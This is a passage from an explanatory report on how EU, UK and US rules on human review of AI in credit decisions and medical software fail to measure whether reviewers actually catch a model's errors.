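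These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, took effect a few days earlier and postponed them. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those that assess credit, is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) lists guidelines on risk management and quality management that the Commission has yet to issue. These could call for more evidence about reviewers.

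Lenders in the EU must already comply with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing a loan. Adding a human reviewer can take a decision outside the article, which gives companies a reason to add one as a formality.

The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a credit score automatically is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Züger and colleagues conclude that a process still counts as automated if a person merely accepts the system's recommendation.

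A lender can't answer that question with $c$ alone, because "draws strongly" applies to all decisions, not only those where the score is wrong. A careful officer may agree with a good model in 97% of cases and look like someone who follows its recommendations without review. Withholding the score from officers on some files would help distinguish the two. If officers make the decision the model recommends in 89% of cases without seeing the score and 97% with it, most of the agreement doesn't depend on the score. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this as proof.

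In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 treats a decision as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. When judging whether involvement is meaningful, an organisation must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The test doesn't limit how many of the model's errors a reviewer can miss, so a loan officer who reads the file and has real authority to overrule the model could plausibly pass it while missing 60% of those errors.

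In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) criticise Article 14 and Article 22 for not distinguishing between arrangements in which a person can only stop the system, makes one decision at the end, or exchanges information with the system throughout. They expect repeated exchanges to bring the greatest safety benefits, because people get more chances to notice problems and apply their own judgement. But repeated exchanges also give the system more chances to influence the person, and Chiodo and colleagues do not support their argument with measured error rates. A regulator could classify arrangements this way but would still need $w$ and $c$ to know which catches more errors.

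### What US guidance asks of banks and medical software

In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, keeps the idea of "effective challenge", in which objective experts critically examine a model. These experts need expertise, enough standing in the bank to get changes made, and "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity". Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) explains that the 2011 version based effective challenge on incentives, competence and influence.

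This independence is organisational, meaning that the people who examine a model have no stake in approving it. They may still make errors on the same cases as the model. They also examine the model as a whole, while a loan officer reviews its individual recommendations. A bank could therefore follow the guidance in full without learning how often its loan officers catch the model's mistakes.

Parts of the guidance would support such a measurement. It recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes, and says this also helps to evaluate any expert judgement the model's design relies on. A bank could extend the comparison to its officers' decisions. The guidance also recommends looking for data and assumptions that several models share, which is the shared difficulty concern applied to models instead of people.

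The regulators say they won't criticise a bank merely for not following the guidance, though they can act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, but according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026), the regulators have promised to ask for information on how banks manage the risks of those systems.

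US law exempts software that gives clinicians recommendations from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. One is that clinicians can "independently" review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains its interpretation of this criterion in the January 2026 guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*.

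The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, which data it uses, how they tested it, and what is missing or unusual about the patient's data. It defines automation bias much as researchers do, including errors of commission and omission. It considers the bias stronger when time is short, so it doesn't regard software for urgent decisions as meeting the criterion.

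Being able to review the basis for a recommendation doesn't make a clinician's errors independent of the software's. In the dermatology study, physicians could read the passages the language model cited, and influence was still 35%. The FDA says only that developers may need to test usability "in some cases" to see whether their software meets the criterion, and its recommendations are not binding.

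Software that analyses medical images can't use this exemption, so AI systems for mammography remain medical devices. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on such devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, with appendices on validating performance and evaluating usability. Henry and Forton (2026), medical device design consultants, report that the draft also covers the usability of the clinician and the AI as a team. The draft creates no obligations, and the FDA has since listed it among the guidance it plans to finalise.

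A manufacturer that tests the same clinicians with and without its software already has nearly everything needed to measure their independence. It would only have to report the results separately for cases the software got right and cases it got wrong.
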